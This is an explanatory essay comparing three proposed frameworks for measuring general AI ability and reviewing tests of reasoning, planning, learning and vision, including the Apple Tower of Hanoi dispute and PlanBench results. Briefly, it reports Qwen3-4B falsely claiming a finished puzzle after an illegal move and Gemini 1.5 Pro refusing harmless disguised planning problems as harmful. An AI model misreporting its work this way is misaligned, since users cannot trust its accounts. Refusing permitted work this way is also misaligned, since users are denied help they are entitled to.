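Hendrycks and colleagues turn CHC's broad abilities into ten domains, each worth ten points out of a hundred. Three of the ten concern memory: working memory, long-term memory storage and long-term memory retrieval. The other seven are mathematics, general knowledge, on-the-spot reasoning, reading and writing, speed, visual processing and auditory processing. In a working memory question, a system might have to add 40 to the list 10, 20, 30 and then reverse it. In a storage test, it might have to recall an address the user mentioned earlier in the day. Retrieval covers producing ideas quickly, such as uses for a pencil, and also avoiding false statements. One sample question is about Napoleon's key strategy in his South African campaign, and the right response is that he never fought there.

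Each domain is divided into narrower abilities, each worth a set number of points. In on-the-spot reasoning, induction (finding the rule behind a set of examples) is worth four points, deduction two, theory of mind (working out what others believe, want and intend) two, planning one and "adaptation" one. Adaptation is tested with the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test, in which the test-taker is told only "right" or "wrong" and has to work out the sorting rule. Speed consists of ten one-point items, including moving a mouse pointer quickly, which therefore counts as much as planning.

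Some of these choices do not come from CHC theory. Planning and theory of mind are not among its standard narrow abilities for fluid reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues also drop the provisional headings for touch and bodily movement that recent versions of the theory include. They add items with machines in mind. Visual processing includes three points for generating images and short videos, and one sample task is to make a video of somebody typing on a keyboard. The list's standard of comparison is a well-educated adult, who could not produce such a video unaided.

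The list specifies tasks and gives examples but does not supply a fixed set of questions. Anyone can grade a system by hand with the best tests available at the time. In the paper's own grading, OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Because the questions are not fixed, a company cannot simply train its system on them, but two graders may disagree. Hendrycks and colleagues do not report how a sample of people would score. They say that 100% represents a highly proficient person who has mastered everything tested. Many well-educated adults would presumably fall short of that, for instance by failing the calculus questions or the tests of musical judgement.

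### DeepMind's levels and faculties

DeepMind's list grew out of *Levels of AGI*, a 2023 paper by Meredith Ringel Morris and seven colleagues. Three of the eight also worked on the new list. The paper classifies systems by generality, as narrow or general, and by performance. An "emerging" system is about as good as an unskilled person, or somewhat better. A "competent" one reaches at least the 50th percentile of skilled adults, an "expert" the 90th and a "virtuoso" the 99th, while a "superhuman" system outperforms everyone. Under this scheme, Deep Blue and AlphaGo were narrow virtuosos, and ChatGPT was an emerging AGI. To reach a given level of general AI, a system must perform at that level on most mental tasks, but the paper does not specify which tasks. The OECD's *Constructing a framework to measure AI capabilities* criticizes definitions of this kind as abstract and hard to measure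 in practice.

Burnell and colleagues supply the missing list, which has eight basic "faculties" and two composite ones:

- **Perception:** taking in information through sight, sound or text.
- **Generation:** producing text, speech and actions, including movements of a robot body.
- **Attention:** focusing on what matters and ignoring distractions.
- **Learning:** acquiring new knowledge and skills.
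- **Memory:** keeping track of information over time.
- **Reasoning:** drawing valid conclusions.
- **Metacognition:** knowing about, monitoring and controlling one's own thinking.
- **Executive functions:** pursuing goals through planning, resisting habitual responses and switching between tasks.
- **Problem solving (composite):** combining the other faculties to deal with a particular problem.
- **Social cognition (composite):** interpreting social information and responding appropriately.

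Burnell and colleagues draw on brain imaging, laboratory experiments, computer models and studies of patients as well as on mental tests. These methods can separate abilities that factor analysis might not. One study they cite found that people with amnesia could learn to read mirror-reversed words about as well as anyone else, though they had trouble remembering the words or the practice sessions. The ability to learn skills can therefore survive when the ability to learn facts is impaired, and the list separates the two. It also separates learning from memory. A system that recalls old facts but cannot update them has failed at learning, while one that takes in a new fact and later loses it has failed at memory.

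Fluid reasoning is one of the central abilities in CHC theory, but here it is only an item under problem solving, because it depends on a mixture of deduction, induction and guessing at the best explanation. Generation means only skill in carrying out an action, so if a robot picks the wrong cup but lifts it smoothly, the problem is in some other faculty.

Burnell and colleagues also propose testing a system in three stages. First, testers give the system a broad set of tasks for each faculty. The tasks should target particular abilities, vary in format and in difficulty for people, and stay private so that no system can train on them. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Next, a large sample of people does the same tasks with the same instructions and access to tools. Finally, testers calculate the percentage of people the system outperforms on each faculty. For example,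 a system that does better than 640 out of 1,000 people on memory is at the 64th percentile for that faculty. The ten results together form an ability profile.

The human sample should represent the adult population, except that everyone in it must have completed upper secondary education, equivalent to an American high-school diploma. Burnell and colleagues argue that real situations call for knowledge and skills that people usually develop fully only in adulthood and through schooling. *Levels of AGI* had compared systems with people who had the relevant skill, such as fluent English speakers for English writing, so systems can probably outperform the new sample more easily on specialised tasks.

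According to the paper, a system that scores above the median on all ten faculties would match the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the people the system outscores on memory may not be the same people it outscores on attention. If the ten faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be below the median on all of them. Human abilities are correlated, so the real figure would be higher, but the share of people the system outscores on all ten could still be far below half.

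Good tests do not yet exist for much of the list. In March 2026 Burnell and colleagues announced a contest to design tests for the five faculties with the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. The contest, on Google's data-science competition website Kaggle, offered $200,000 in prizes, including four grand prizes of $25,000. According to the Eros Innovation press release *Eros GenAI Researchers Win Grand Prize in Google DeepMind × Kaggle AGI* (2026), two of the company's researchers won a grand prize for GAUGE, a test of metacognition. GAUGE checks how accurately a language model judges its own confidence and whether it declines to answer when it is unsure. The winners tried it on eight models, with questions on mathematics, logic and facts.

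Its design exposes a difficulty with the heading. A model that rates its chance of being right as low and then answers anyway may be unable to use that estimate, or it may just tend to answer, perhaps because its developers rewarded it for doing so. The second would be a propensity, which Burnell and colleagues mean to leave out. nocode.tech's *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind* reports that commenters dismissed one of the contest's grand-prize entries as "blatant AI slop". Neither the insult nor the prize is strong evidence of whether a test is sound, and the entries would still need the independent audit specified in the framework.

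### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD's scales of AI ability are meant to help governments judge how AI might affect jobs and schools. Seven of them cover vision, manipulation of objects, robotic intelligence, language, problem solving, social interaction and creativity. Another combines metacognition with critical thinking, and the last combines knowledge, learning and memory. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts developed them over five years, and 25 outside researchers reviewed them in late 2024. The OECD also drafted a scale for consciousness, but put it in a technical report instead of the published set.

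Each scale runs from level 1, for problems that AI has already solved, to level 5, for performance that matches every aspect of the human ability. The levels differ in kind. On the scale for knowledge, learning and memory, a level 1 system looks up entries in structured tables, and a level 2 system searches loosely organised text. A level 3 system extracts meaning from huge amounts of data and applies it to new cases, but does not learn in real time. A level 4 system learns in real time by interacting with the world, and a level 5 system combines all these kinds of knowledge and memory as flexibly as a person does.

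The OECD's ratings give the highest level at which any AI system performs reliably, so a rating need not apply to a particular product. Its experts use test results where they exist and their own judgement elsewhere. Few formal tests were available for creativity and social interaction. For vision, the experts examined 120 applications from a database of more than 600 and found about half at level 2, three at level 4 and none at level 5. They also rated 32 component skills, such as detecting and locating objects, using the research literature, a survey of computer scientists and answers from ChatGPT.

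Each level combines several requirements, so a single rating can hide differences between a system's abilities. On problem solving, the OECD found that language models could accept problems in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but could reliably solve only level 1 problems. Specialised planning programs were at level 2 and often better than people, but someone had to translate the problem into formal terms first.

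The top levels are also uneven. Level 5 in vision is ordinary human eyesight. In creativity, level 4 already matches the general population, and level 5 includes writing an international bestseller that critics admire. The OECD acknowledges that its scales sometimes refer to average people and sometimes to experts, but it still suggests level 5 on all nine as a possible benchmark for AGI. A machine would need only average ability in vision to meet it, but exceptional ability in creativity.

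These ratings date from November 2024, so they describe systems that are now about two years old. The OECD published the scales as a "beta" version and planned a first update for early 2026, then a full version after it had gathered feedback and settled on a procedure for updates. As of early October 2026, it does not appear to have released revised scales. However, the OECD (2026) has mapped the existing scales onto occupations to estimate how exposed each is to AI.

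### Where the lists differ

| Ability | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | On-the-spot reasoning; also mathematics | Reasoning; also problem solving | Problem solving |
| Planning | One point within on-the-spot reasoning | Executive functions | Within problem solving |
| Learning | Long-term memory storage | Learning | Knowledge, learning and memory |
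| Perception | Visual and auditory processing | Perception | Vision; speech comes under language |
| Social understanding | Spread over reasoning, knowledge and vision | Social cognition, a composite faculty | Social interaction |
| Object manipulation | Excluded | Motor control, within generation | Manipulation; robotic intelligence |
| Creativity | No heading; partly under memory retrieval | Outside the faculties; some components included | Creativity |
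| Speed | Speed, worth ten points | Outside the faculties; measured alongside them | No scale |

Object manipulation shows most clearly how a list's purpose affects what it includes. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out motor skill, since they are measuring the mind and not "the quality of its actuators or sensors". The OECD needs it in a list meant for analysing jobs, because nurses, cooks and electricians work with their hands. *Levels of AGI* had also set physical tasks aside, but Burnell and colleagues include control of a body as one of several kinds of output.

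Counting speed as an ability fits less well with the aims of the first list. Psychologists have good reason to test speed in people, because people all have roughly the same kind of brain. An AI system can become faster because its owner buys better chips, and it would then score higher on Hendrycks and colleagues' list for something very like the quality of its actuators. Burnell and colleagues agree that speed is partly mental, since it depends on how a system approaches a problem, but it also depends on hardware and network connections. They therefore recommend recording speed for every faculty without making it a faculty of its own, which seems the better solution.

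Hendrycks and colleagues give social understanding no domain of its own. They count theory of mind towards reasoning, understanding other people's feelings towards common sense, and recognising facial expressions towards vision. A system that was very poor at understanding people might lose only a few points, spread across three places, and a reader of its ten domain scores could easily miss the problem. The problem would appear on the other two lists as a low result under a single heading.

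The OECD goes further and counts having a body as part of social ability. It grants that strangers can interact briefly without a body, but says that full human interaction takes place over time between distinct individuals who are physically present. One of its examples is attracting a waiter's attention. This requirement is sensible for a robot that will work in a restaurant, but harder to defend as a measure of how well a system understands people, because someone who is paralysed and communicates by typing may understand others perfectly. A text-based system may fall short of the top of this scale because it lacks insight into people or only because it cannot gesture, and the overall level does not show which.

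Creativity is hard to test because it usually means producing something both new and good, and people disagree about what is good. Burnell and colleagues leave it out of their list for this reason. They add that novelty and quality may be features of intelligent behaviour in general, and that their list already covers some of what creativity requires, such as knowledge and flexible thinking. Hendrycks and colleagues include the standard psychological exercise of listing many uses for an object, but as a test of retrieving ideas from memory. The OECD scores the value, novelty and surprise of what a system makes, and its top level also requires the system to choose what to create based on its own goals. That last condition concerns what a system is inclined to do, so a brilliant composer who worked only on commission would not meet it.

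### Whether human categories fit machines

All three lists face the objection that they are too human-centred. People have a small working memory and a separate long-term store because of how their brains work, and a machine might do the same things without either. Burnell and colleagues concede much of this, calling it possible, "even likely", that some aspects of human cognition are irrelevant to artificial systems. They also expect machines to have abilities that people lack. Current systems already take in text directly, without seeing or hearing it, and some perceive their surroundings with laser range-finding. For memory, the DeepMind list covers only how much information a system can keep track of, for how long and how accurately, without the human division into short-term and long-term stores.

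This concession is hard to reconcile with another claim in the same paper, that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten faculties will probably be unable to do some real tasks that most people can do. If a faculty doesn't matter for machines, a weakness in it should do little harm. Burnell and colleagues present the claim as an untested hypothesis. Testing it would require systems that are weak in one faculty, such as attention, and strong in the rest. If those systems did as well as others on work that seems to demand attention, attention would not belong on a list for machines.

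Hendrycks and colleagues defend the human model more firmly. They write that humans are the only existing example of general intelligence, and they argue that machines' substitutes for human abilities tend to fail. For example, developers often make up for a language model's lack of long-term memory by giving it a very long text to read before each task, such as all of a company's program code. Hendrycks and colleagues call this a "contortion" and say that it takes a lot of computing power and fails when a task needs weeks of accumulated experience.

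If they are right about where the substitute fails, the human category is useful because it helps us predict how the machine will behave. But their argument is about a particular method. A system that kept well-organised notes and consulted them reliably for months would have the benefits of long-term memory, whatever its design. Burnell and colleagues would be more likely to credit it with that ability, since they test a whole system, including its built-in tools.

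The OECD's defence is more practical: it wants to know what AI could do in human jobs, and human abilities stay much the same while AI changes, so scales based on them should not need constant redesign. These are good reasons to use human headings for studying employment, but they do not support the claim that intelligence in general divides up in the same way. The OECD's suggestion about AGI relies on something closer to that claim.

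### Whose idea of intelligence

In *The Problem with Intelligence* (2020), the philosopher Stephen Cave raises a different objection. He argues that the concept has never been value-neutral. People have used supposed differences in intelligence to justify colonial rule, slavery and the exclusion of women from public life. He thinks this history still affects debates about AI, for example by encouraging people to prize intelligence above other qualities and to associate it with the professional classes. Borhane Blili-Hamelin, Leif Hancox-Li and Andrew Smart extended the argument to AGI in *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024). They examined a range of definitions and found that each involved political and ethical choices, which were often presented as merely technical. They want more people to take part in those choices.

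Readers may infer from a system's higher score that it is more valuable or should be in charge. Cave's argument has more force against that inference than against the items on these lists. None of the three lists supports the inference, but a single score labelled "general intelligence" may well encourage it. Cave's history does not show that any item is a bad measure, since a test of working memory could be accurate even if earlier psychologists had used mental tests for terrible purposes.

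The argument about hidden choices applies more directly, as examples from all three lists show. Hendrycks and colleagues test general knowledge with questions about American civil rights, the Congress of Vienna and Greek sculpture, and make three points depend on correct English usage. They give a point for musical judgement but none for a carpenter's skill with wood. Burnell and colleagues leave adults without secondary education out of the human standard. The OECD cites a clothing style that "dominates the fashion market" as an example of the highest creativity, which treats sales as a measure of artistic worth.

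These choices would remain even with better statistics, because factor analysis starts from tests that researchers have already chosen. If psychologists had spent a century testing how well people comfort a frightened child, CHC theory might include another broad ability.

Hendrycks and colleagues admit that their examples are specific to English and not culturally neutral, and that other weightings would be reasonable. They hope future work will adapt the tests to other languages and cultures. Burnell and colleagues call their list a starting point, and the OECD invites outsiders to help revise its scales. These are fair replies to complaints about particular items, but they leave open the more basic question of who should decide what belongs on such a list. So far, the people deciding have been mostly academics, AI researchers and invited experts.

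*Stop Treating 'AGI' as the North-Star Goal of AI Research* (Blili-Hamelin et al., 2025) recommends that researchers replace the general aim of AGI with more specific goals, so that others can see and dispute the values behind them. Much of the OECD's list is already this specific. Someone who objects to its scale for manipulating objects can check the scale against what workers actually do with their hands. The other two lists aim at general intelligence itself, so a critic who thinks that kindness or manual skill belongs on them has no comparable way to settle the matter.

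## How reasoning, planning and learning are tested

All three current lists include reasoning, planning and learning in some form. People treat these abilities as markers of intelligence because they let a system deal with problems it wasn't prepared for. They are hard to test because a good test item has to be new to the system, and a language model's training text is so large that it may include something very similar.

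### Four kinds of reasoning

Deduction means drawing a conclusion that must be true if the premises are. Hendrycks and colleagues test it with a puzzle about four people. David knows Jack, who is a friend of Mr. Zhang, and Jack knows Ms. Lin, who is a friend of David. Everyone in the group who knows Jack has a master's degree, and everyone in the group who knows Ms. Lin comes from Shanghai. The question is who has a master's degree and comes from Shanghai. David and Mr. Zhang know Jack, and David and Jack know Ms. Lin, so the answer is David. Even this deduction depends on an unstated premise, that friends know each other.

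Induction means finding a general rule behind a set of examples. Someone who sees 2, 6, 12, 20 may notice that the gaps grow by two each time and expect 30. The conclusion is not guaranteed, since other rules fit the same four numbers. The coloured-grid puzzles of the ARC-AGI benchmark are a well-known test of induction.

Abduction is inferring the best explanation for an observation. A mechanic who hears a car click without starting may infer that the battery is flat, but could be wrong. Analogy applies a relationship from one case to another, as in "hand is to glove as foot is to what?" Both are harder to score than deduction because several answers can be reasonable, such as "sock" and "shoe" in the glove analogy.

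Hendrycks and colleagues gave GPT-4 no points for deduction or induction. GPT-5 got both points for deduction and two of the four for induction. Their list has no separate points for abduction or analogy.

A high score may reflect memory instead of reasoning, so Hendrycks and colleagues advise testers to rephrase questions or use similar new ones. Bean and colleagues report that models did significantly worse on new questions in the style of GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, 2025) reports a similar pattern in the AIME mathematics competition. People did better on the 2025 questions than on the 2024 ones, but models did worse, possibly because the older questions were in their training text.

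### The Apple puzzle dispute

Shojaee and colleagues chose four puzzles because they could raise the difficulty of each one step at a time: the Tower of Hanoi, a game in which two rows of checkers swap sides, a river crossing, and a puzzle about rearranging stacked blocks. In the river crossing, actors and their agents share a small boat, and no actor may be with another's agent unless their own agent is there too.

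In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare. A larger disk may never sit on a smaller one. To move *n* disks, the solver moves the top *n* − 1 to the spare peg, then moves the largest disk, then moves the *n* − 1 back on top of it. Each extra disk doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks take 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. Five disks take 31 moves, eight take 255 and ten take 1,023.

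Apple's researchers compared standard language models with reasoning models, which write out their working at length before they answer. They ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and allowed up to 64,000 tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. A program checked every move and accepted any valid solution, however long.

On small puzzles, the standard models did as well as the reasoning models or better, and used less text. The reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles. Beyond a certain size, both kinds got almost nothing right. Near that point, the reasoning models also began to write out less reasoning, though they were still well below their length limit. Giving them the procedure for solving the puzzle hardly helped.

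The models' failures did not depend only on the length of the solution. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the five-disk Hanoi puzzle, which takes 31 moves, but it failed the river crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that larger river crossings are scarce on the web, so models had probably seen few of them in training. If so, the scores partly measure familiarity with each puzzle.

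*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025) argued that the failures came mainly from the experiment's design. According to the paper's acknowledgements, Anthropic's model Claude Opus did most of the writing. One objection, which was clearly right, was that Apple had marked models wrong for not solving river-crossing puzzles that have no solution, those with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, and they reply that most models already failed at three pairs.

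Lawsen also argued that models run out of tokens. At about ten tokens per move, a full solution for 12 disks fits within the 64,000-token limit, but one for 13 does not. Apple has removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks. But eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and many of the failures began there. Lawsen attributes these to models cutting long answers short before they reach the limit, and one model's output did include a statement that it was doing so. This cannot fully explain the failures, because an answer that stops early is incomplete, whereas Apple's checker typically found an illegal move around the fortieth of the 255 moves.

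*BeyondBench* (2025) gives an example of such a failure by a small model, Qwen3-4B, on seven disks. The first 22 of the 127 moves needed were correct. The model then put a disk on a smaller one, and its answer ended after 63 moves with the claim that every disk was in place.

Small errors adding up over a long solution don't seem to explain the collapse either. If a model solves 95% of five-disk puzzles and is equally likely to make an error at every move, it should solve about 66% of eight-disk puzzles. The actual figure was close to zero, so the models must have been making more errors per move on the larger puzzles.

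Finally, in what Lawsen acknowledges was a small trial, several models were asked for a short program that would print the solution for 15 disks, and they nearly always wrote a correct one. Such programs appear in many textbooks, so writing one is better evidence of knowledge than of reasoning. I would conclude from Apple's results only that the reasoning models of early 2025 could not reliably carry out a long, exact procedure in writing. Many people would probably lose their place in 255 moves too, but Shojaee and colleagues did not test any people.

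Later tests partly support the Hanoi result. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro solve the puzzle a few moves at a time, so that the length of the full solution was no longer an obstacle, and the model still began to struggle at around eight disks. It also solved river crossings with more than 100 pairs when the puzzles had a solution. These puzzles are easier than their size suggests, because with a boat that holds four, two pairs can always cross and one pair can bring the boat back, however many are waiting.

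Newer models can carry out long procedures in at least some settings. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) report in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* that GPT-5, without using tools, wrote a valid 1,729-step plan for operating a lift.

### A planning problem in plain and disguised words

Apple's fourth puzzle is a version of Blocksworld, which planning researchers have used for decades. A robot hand moves blocks one at a time. *Search, Fail, Recover* (2026) describes four actions: picking up a block from the table, putting one down, stacking one on another, and unstacking it. The hand can only take a block that has nothing on top.

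A small problem adapted from an example in *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) starts with block A on B, B on C, and D alone. The goal is to have C on A and B on D. The hand has to remove A first and must put it on the table rather than on D, the obvious free place, because B has to go on D. The plan takes six steps.

Mystery Blocksworld is Blocksworld with different words. "A is on B" becomes "A craves B", and the four actions become attack, succumb, overcome and feast. *From Solver Feedback to Faithful Plans* (2026) notes that the actions' effects stay the same.

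| Step | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Unstack A from B | Feast A from B |
| 2 | Put down A | Succumb A |
| 3 | Unstack B from C | Feast B from C |
| 4 | Stack B on D | Overcome B from D |
| 5 | Pick up C | Attack C |
| 6 | Stack C on A | Overcome C from A |

A conventional planning program ignores what the words mean, so it does equally well on the plain and disguised versions. A language model that does much worse on the disguised version must have been getting help from the words in the plain one. It may know from its training text how people usually stack blocks. People would also find the disguised version harder, since they could no longer picture the blocks, so a drop in the score does not prove that a system can't plan at all, but it does mean that the plain score overstates how well the system would plan in an unfamiliar setting.

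PlanBench, a benchmark from 2022, includes 600 plain problems and 600 disguised ones, each with three to five blocks. In *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*, Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024) found that the best standard model solved 62.6% of the plain problems, while none reached 5% on the disguised ones. (Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the disguised problems as harmful.) GPT-4 solved only 10% of the disguised problems even when the researchers supplied a translation of the disguised words. Success on one version did not clearly predict success on the other, so these two parts of PlanBench did not show convergent validity.

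OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1-preview, was a large improvement, solving 97.8% of the plain problems and 52.8% of the disguised ones. When Valmeekam and colleagues used random strings of letters as names, in case the usual disguise had appeared in the training text, it solved 37.3%. It solved about 24% of 110 plain problems with up to 20 blocks. On 100 small problems with impossible goals, it recognised this 27 times and wrote a full but useless plan 54 times.

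In the newest PlanBench results, some models score close to the maximum. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025), since updated with newer models, reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged 97% on four sets of problems, including Mystery Blocksworld. GPT-5.4 did much worse by itself, but it scored 100% on three of the sets and over 90% on the fourth as part of a larger system, which translates each problem into a formal language and passes it to a conventional planning program. Those scores measure the whole system, in which the language model mostly does the translation.

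Corrêa and colleagues set a much harder test, with 45 new problems in each of eight settings. Some of the Blocksworld problems have hundreds of blocks. They also made a version of every problem disguised with random strings. They gave the plain versions to conventional planners, with a limit of 30 minutes per problem, and the strongest planner solved 234 of the 360.

| Model | Plain words, of 360 | Disguised, of 360 |
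|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |

Disguising the familiar words in the problems reduced the number GPT-5 solved by about a quarter and the number Gemini 3.1 Pro solved by about 6%. The better models depend less on familiar words, which is good evidence that they can plan and are not just recalling how such problems usually go.

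Gemini 3.1 Pro's written working shows that it often recognised four of the disguised settings, including Blocksworld, so it might have drawn on what it had read about them. But with the disguise, it solved seven fewer problems both in those four settings (97, down from 104) and in the four it never recognised (134, down from 141), so recognition doesn't appear to have helped much.

These scores don't reflect how short a plan is, because Corrêa and colleagues accept any plan that works. In Blocksworld, the model often puts every block on the table and builds the goal arrangement from there. On the problem above, this method takes eight steps instead of six. Conventional planners are still far better at finding the shortest plan, and they use much less computing power.

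Papers also still cite outdated results. The best models no longer reliably fail beyond a few blocks, but *Search, Fail, Recover*, from July 2026, still says that standard models do, citing studies from 2023 and 2024.

### METR's time horizon

In puzzles of this kind, all the rules are given in advance, which is rarely true of real work. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, uses tasks closer to real work, mostly in software. It measures a system's time horizon, which is the length of task the system can complete at a stated success rate. A task's length is the time a skilled human takes to do it.

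METR first times skilled people on each task. AI systems then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve that relates a system's chance of success to the time people needed. In a simple form of the curve, the chance of success on a task of length *t* is 1 ÷ (1 + (*t*/*h*)<sup>*b*</sup>), where *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. If *h* is 60 minutes and *b* is 1, the system succeeds on half of the one-hour tasks, 80% of the 15-minute tasks and 20% of the four-hour tasks. Its 80% time horizon is therefore 15 minutes. All these times are how long the tasks take people, and the system itself may take much less.

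METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, from January 2026, gives 50% horizons of 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 214 minutes for GPT-5. In March METR corrected its method, which lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, the figure is about 12 hours. In May METR put an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. The suite has few tasks that long, so there is little data to fit the curve at that end. METR also described its June figures for GPT-5.6 Sol as not robust. The Claude Opus 4.6 figure is therefore the latest one that is reasonably reliable.

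A longer time horizon is good evidence that a system can do more software work unaided, but it doesn't show which ability improved. People sometimes treat the time horizon as a measure of planning because long tasks seem to need plans, but those tasks also require knowledge of programming, skill with tools and the ability to notice mistakes. Suppose a four-hour task consists of 40 steps and a system gets each one wrong 1.7% of the time, with no chance to recover. It will finish about half of such tasks. If its developers halve the error rate, it will finish about half of the tasks with 80 steps, so its time horizon doubles even if it plans no better than before.

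### Learning within a conversation and lasting learning

A language model learns from examples during training, and its developers then usually fix the numbers that store what it has learned. It can still learn during a conversation, because it rereads the conversation each time it replies. If a user explains that "to flim" means to fold a napkin into a triangle, the model can then use the word correctly, but only in that conversation.

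Testers can measure the first kind of learning with invented words or rules, which a model cannot have encountered before. GPT-5 got no credit for one such test, the card-sorting task in Hendrycks and colleagues' list. A failure on this task may have several causes, such as trouble seeing the cards or remembering earlier answers.

Lasting learning is a stronger marker of intelligence, because without it a system cannot build on its experience. Hendrycks and colleagues test it as long-term memory storage, with requests that depend on an earlier session, such as naming a person the system met yesterday or formatting a balance sheet to the standard the user explained earlier in the week. They gave GPT-5 zero points for linking pieces of information (out of four), remembering the gist of stories and events (out of three), and exact recall (out of three).

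Many systems can now save notes and look them up in later conversations. In *A Taxonomy of Cognitive Capability Gaps in Generative and Agentic AI*, Akinrele, Penchala and colleagues (2026) survey methods for doing this and conclude that the methods substantially improve what a system retains and retrieves, but that the memory mostly remains outside the model.

If graders followed the sample questions literally, a 2026 system with a good memory feature should no longer score zero, because an address or a shopping list is easy to save and look up. But Hendrycks and colleagues argue that looking up stored facts is no substitute for memory that is part of the system, such as a component that keeps adjusting the model's weights as it gains experience. A grader who required built-in memory might still give very few points. Burnell and colleagues would have no reason to require it, since they test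 whole systems.

Storing a fact is also easier than learning from it. Suppose a user says that her office has moved from Leeds to York. A system that keeps notes can repeat this a month later. It has learned more if it also stops suggesting lunch places in Leeds and works out that her old train ticket is useless. Akinrele and colleagues report that models often fail to update related beliefs when a fact changes. Testing for such updates some weeks after the original conversation would reveal more about learning than asking the system to repeat an address.

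### A review of 445 benchmarks

Many other tests are also only weakly linked to the ability they are named for. Bean and colleagues searched 46,114 papers, published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024, for new language model benchmarks. They used keywords to narrow these to 2,189 papers and a language model to narrow them further to 522. A team of 29 experts then read those papers and kept 445. The experts answered 21 questions about how each paper defined the ability, chose its tasks, scored the answers and justified its claims. Reasoning was the most common subject, at 18.5%, or about 82 benchmarks.

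About 78% of the papers defined what they meant to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were of contested ideas. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and about 12% took their questions solely from easily available data. More than 81% scored answers at least partly by exact match, which can penalise a correct answer in the wrong format. Only 16% used error margins or statistical tests to compare models, so readers of the rest could not tell whether a small lead was due to luck. Some 53.4% offered any evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to measure.

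These percentages are approximate. Most papers had only one main reviewer, and when two people reviewed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The review leaves out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, including some of the most widely quoted. It mainly examined how papers described and defended their tests rather than checking the scores, and a test can be good even if its paper doesn't discuss validity.

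Bean and colleagues recommend eight practices, including a precise definition of what is being tested, new questions that are kept private, and an analysis of the mistakes models make. They apply these to GSM8K and judge it a generally valid test of solving school maths problems, although leaked questions have probably raised scores over time. They are more doubtful that the same scores are evidence of logical reasoning in general.

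## How perception, social understanding and manipulation are tested

Most tests of reasoning and planning give the system all the facts it needs. Someone clearing a table after dinner, however, has to see which glasses are full, pick them up without spilling anything and notice that one guest is still drinking. Nearly every adult can do this, but engineers have found it much harder to build a machine that clears tables than one that plays chess.

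### Moravec's paradox

The roboticist Hans Moravec described this pattern in his 1988 book *Mind Children*, writing that it is comparatively easy to make a computer perform like an adult on intelligence tests or at draughts, and difficult or impossible to give it the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. He attributed this to evolution, which has had about a billion years to improve animals' senses and movements but perhaps less than 100,000 years to improve abstract thought. People are therefore so good at seeing and moving that they don't notice how difficult these are, while abstract thought seems harder than it is because they are still rather bad at it. On this account, the older a human skill is, the harder it should be to reproduce in a machine.

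The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubts that the paradox predicts anything, and thinks it describes which problems AI researchers find worth working on. Researchers have little reason to discuss tasks that are easy for both people and machines, or too hard for both. If they leave those out, the remaining examples will fit the paradox whether or not the evolutionary explanation is true.

If machines are bad at seeing and moving because these are very old skills, they should also be bad at social understanding, since judging other people's motives is a very old skill too. Researchers can check this prediction.

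### Tests of vision

In a counting test, a system counts the objects of a given kind in a picture. In a mental rotation test, it is given two drawings of a block figure and decides whether the second shows the same figure from another angle or its mirror image. In a spatial search test, it must find a target, such as one red circle among red squares and blue circles. Most adults can do simple versions of all three, and testers can make them harder by adding objects, clutter or larger rotations.

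A system with wide general knowledge can answer many questions about a photograph without examining it closely. If the picture shows a dog, "four" is a safe answer to a question about how many legs it has. A drawing of a dog with five legs tests counting better, because relying on general knowledge gives the wrong answer. Mental rotation tests also require close examination if the figures are new, because general knowledge doesn't help distinguish a heap of blocks from its mirror image.

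The OECD's vision scale measures how well a system copes with different scenes, conditions and tasks. A level 1 system does one job, such as reading postcodes, under controlled conditions. A level 2 system copes with some variation in lighting and position, as in face detection. A level 3 system combines several tasks, such as tracking the road, the weather and pedestrians for a self-driving car. A level 4 system comes close to human performance on many tasks, and level 5 is ordinary human eyesight. The OECD rated AI vision at level 3, although a third of the component skills it examined were only at level 2.

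Language models still seem to be bad at working out what a scene looks like from somewhere else, at least from a written description. *CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, January 2026) tested 22 models on more than 8,000 multiple-choice questions about what other people think, feel and perceive. On the perception questions, some of which ask what another person can see from where they are, the median accuracy was only about 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options. Models that score below chance are probably making a consistent mistake, such as choosing the view from the wrong side. The models had to answer with only a letter, so the result may underestimate those that do better when they write out their working.

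### Handling objects

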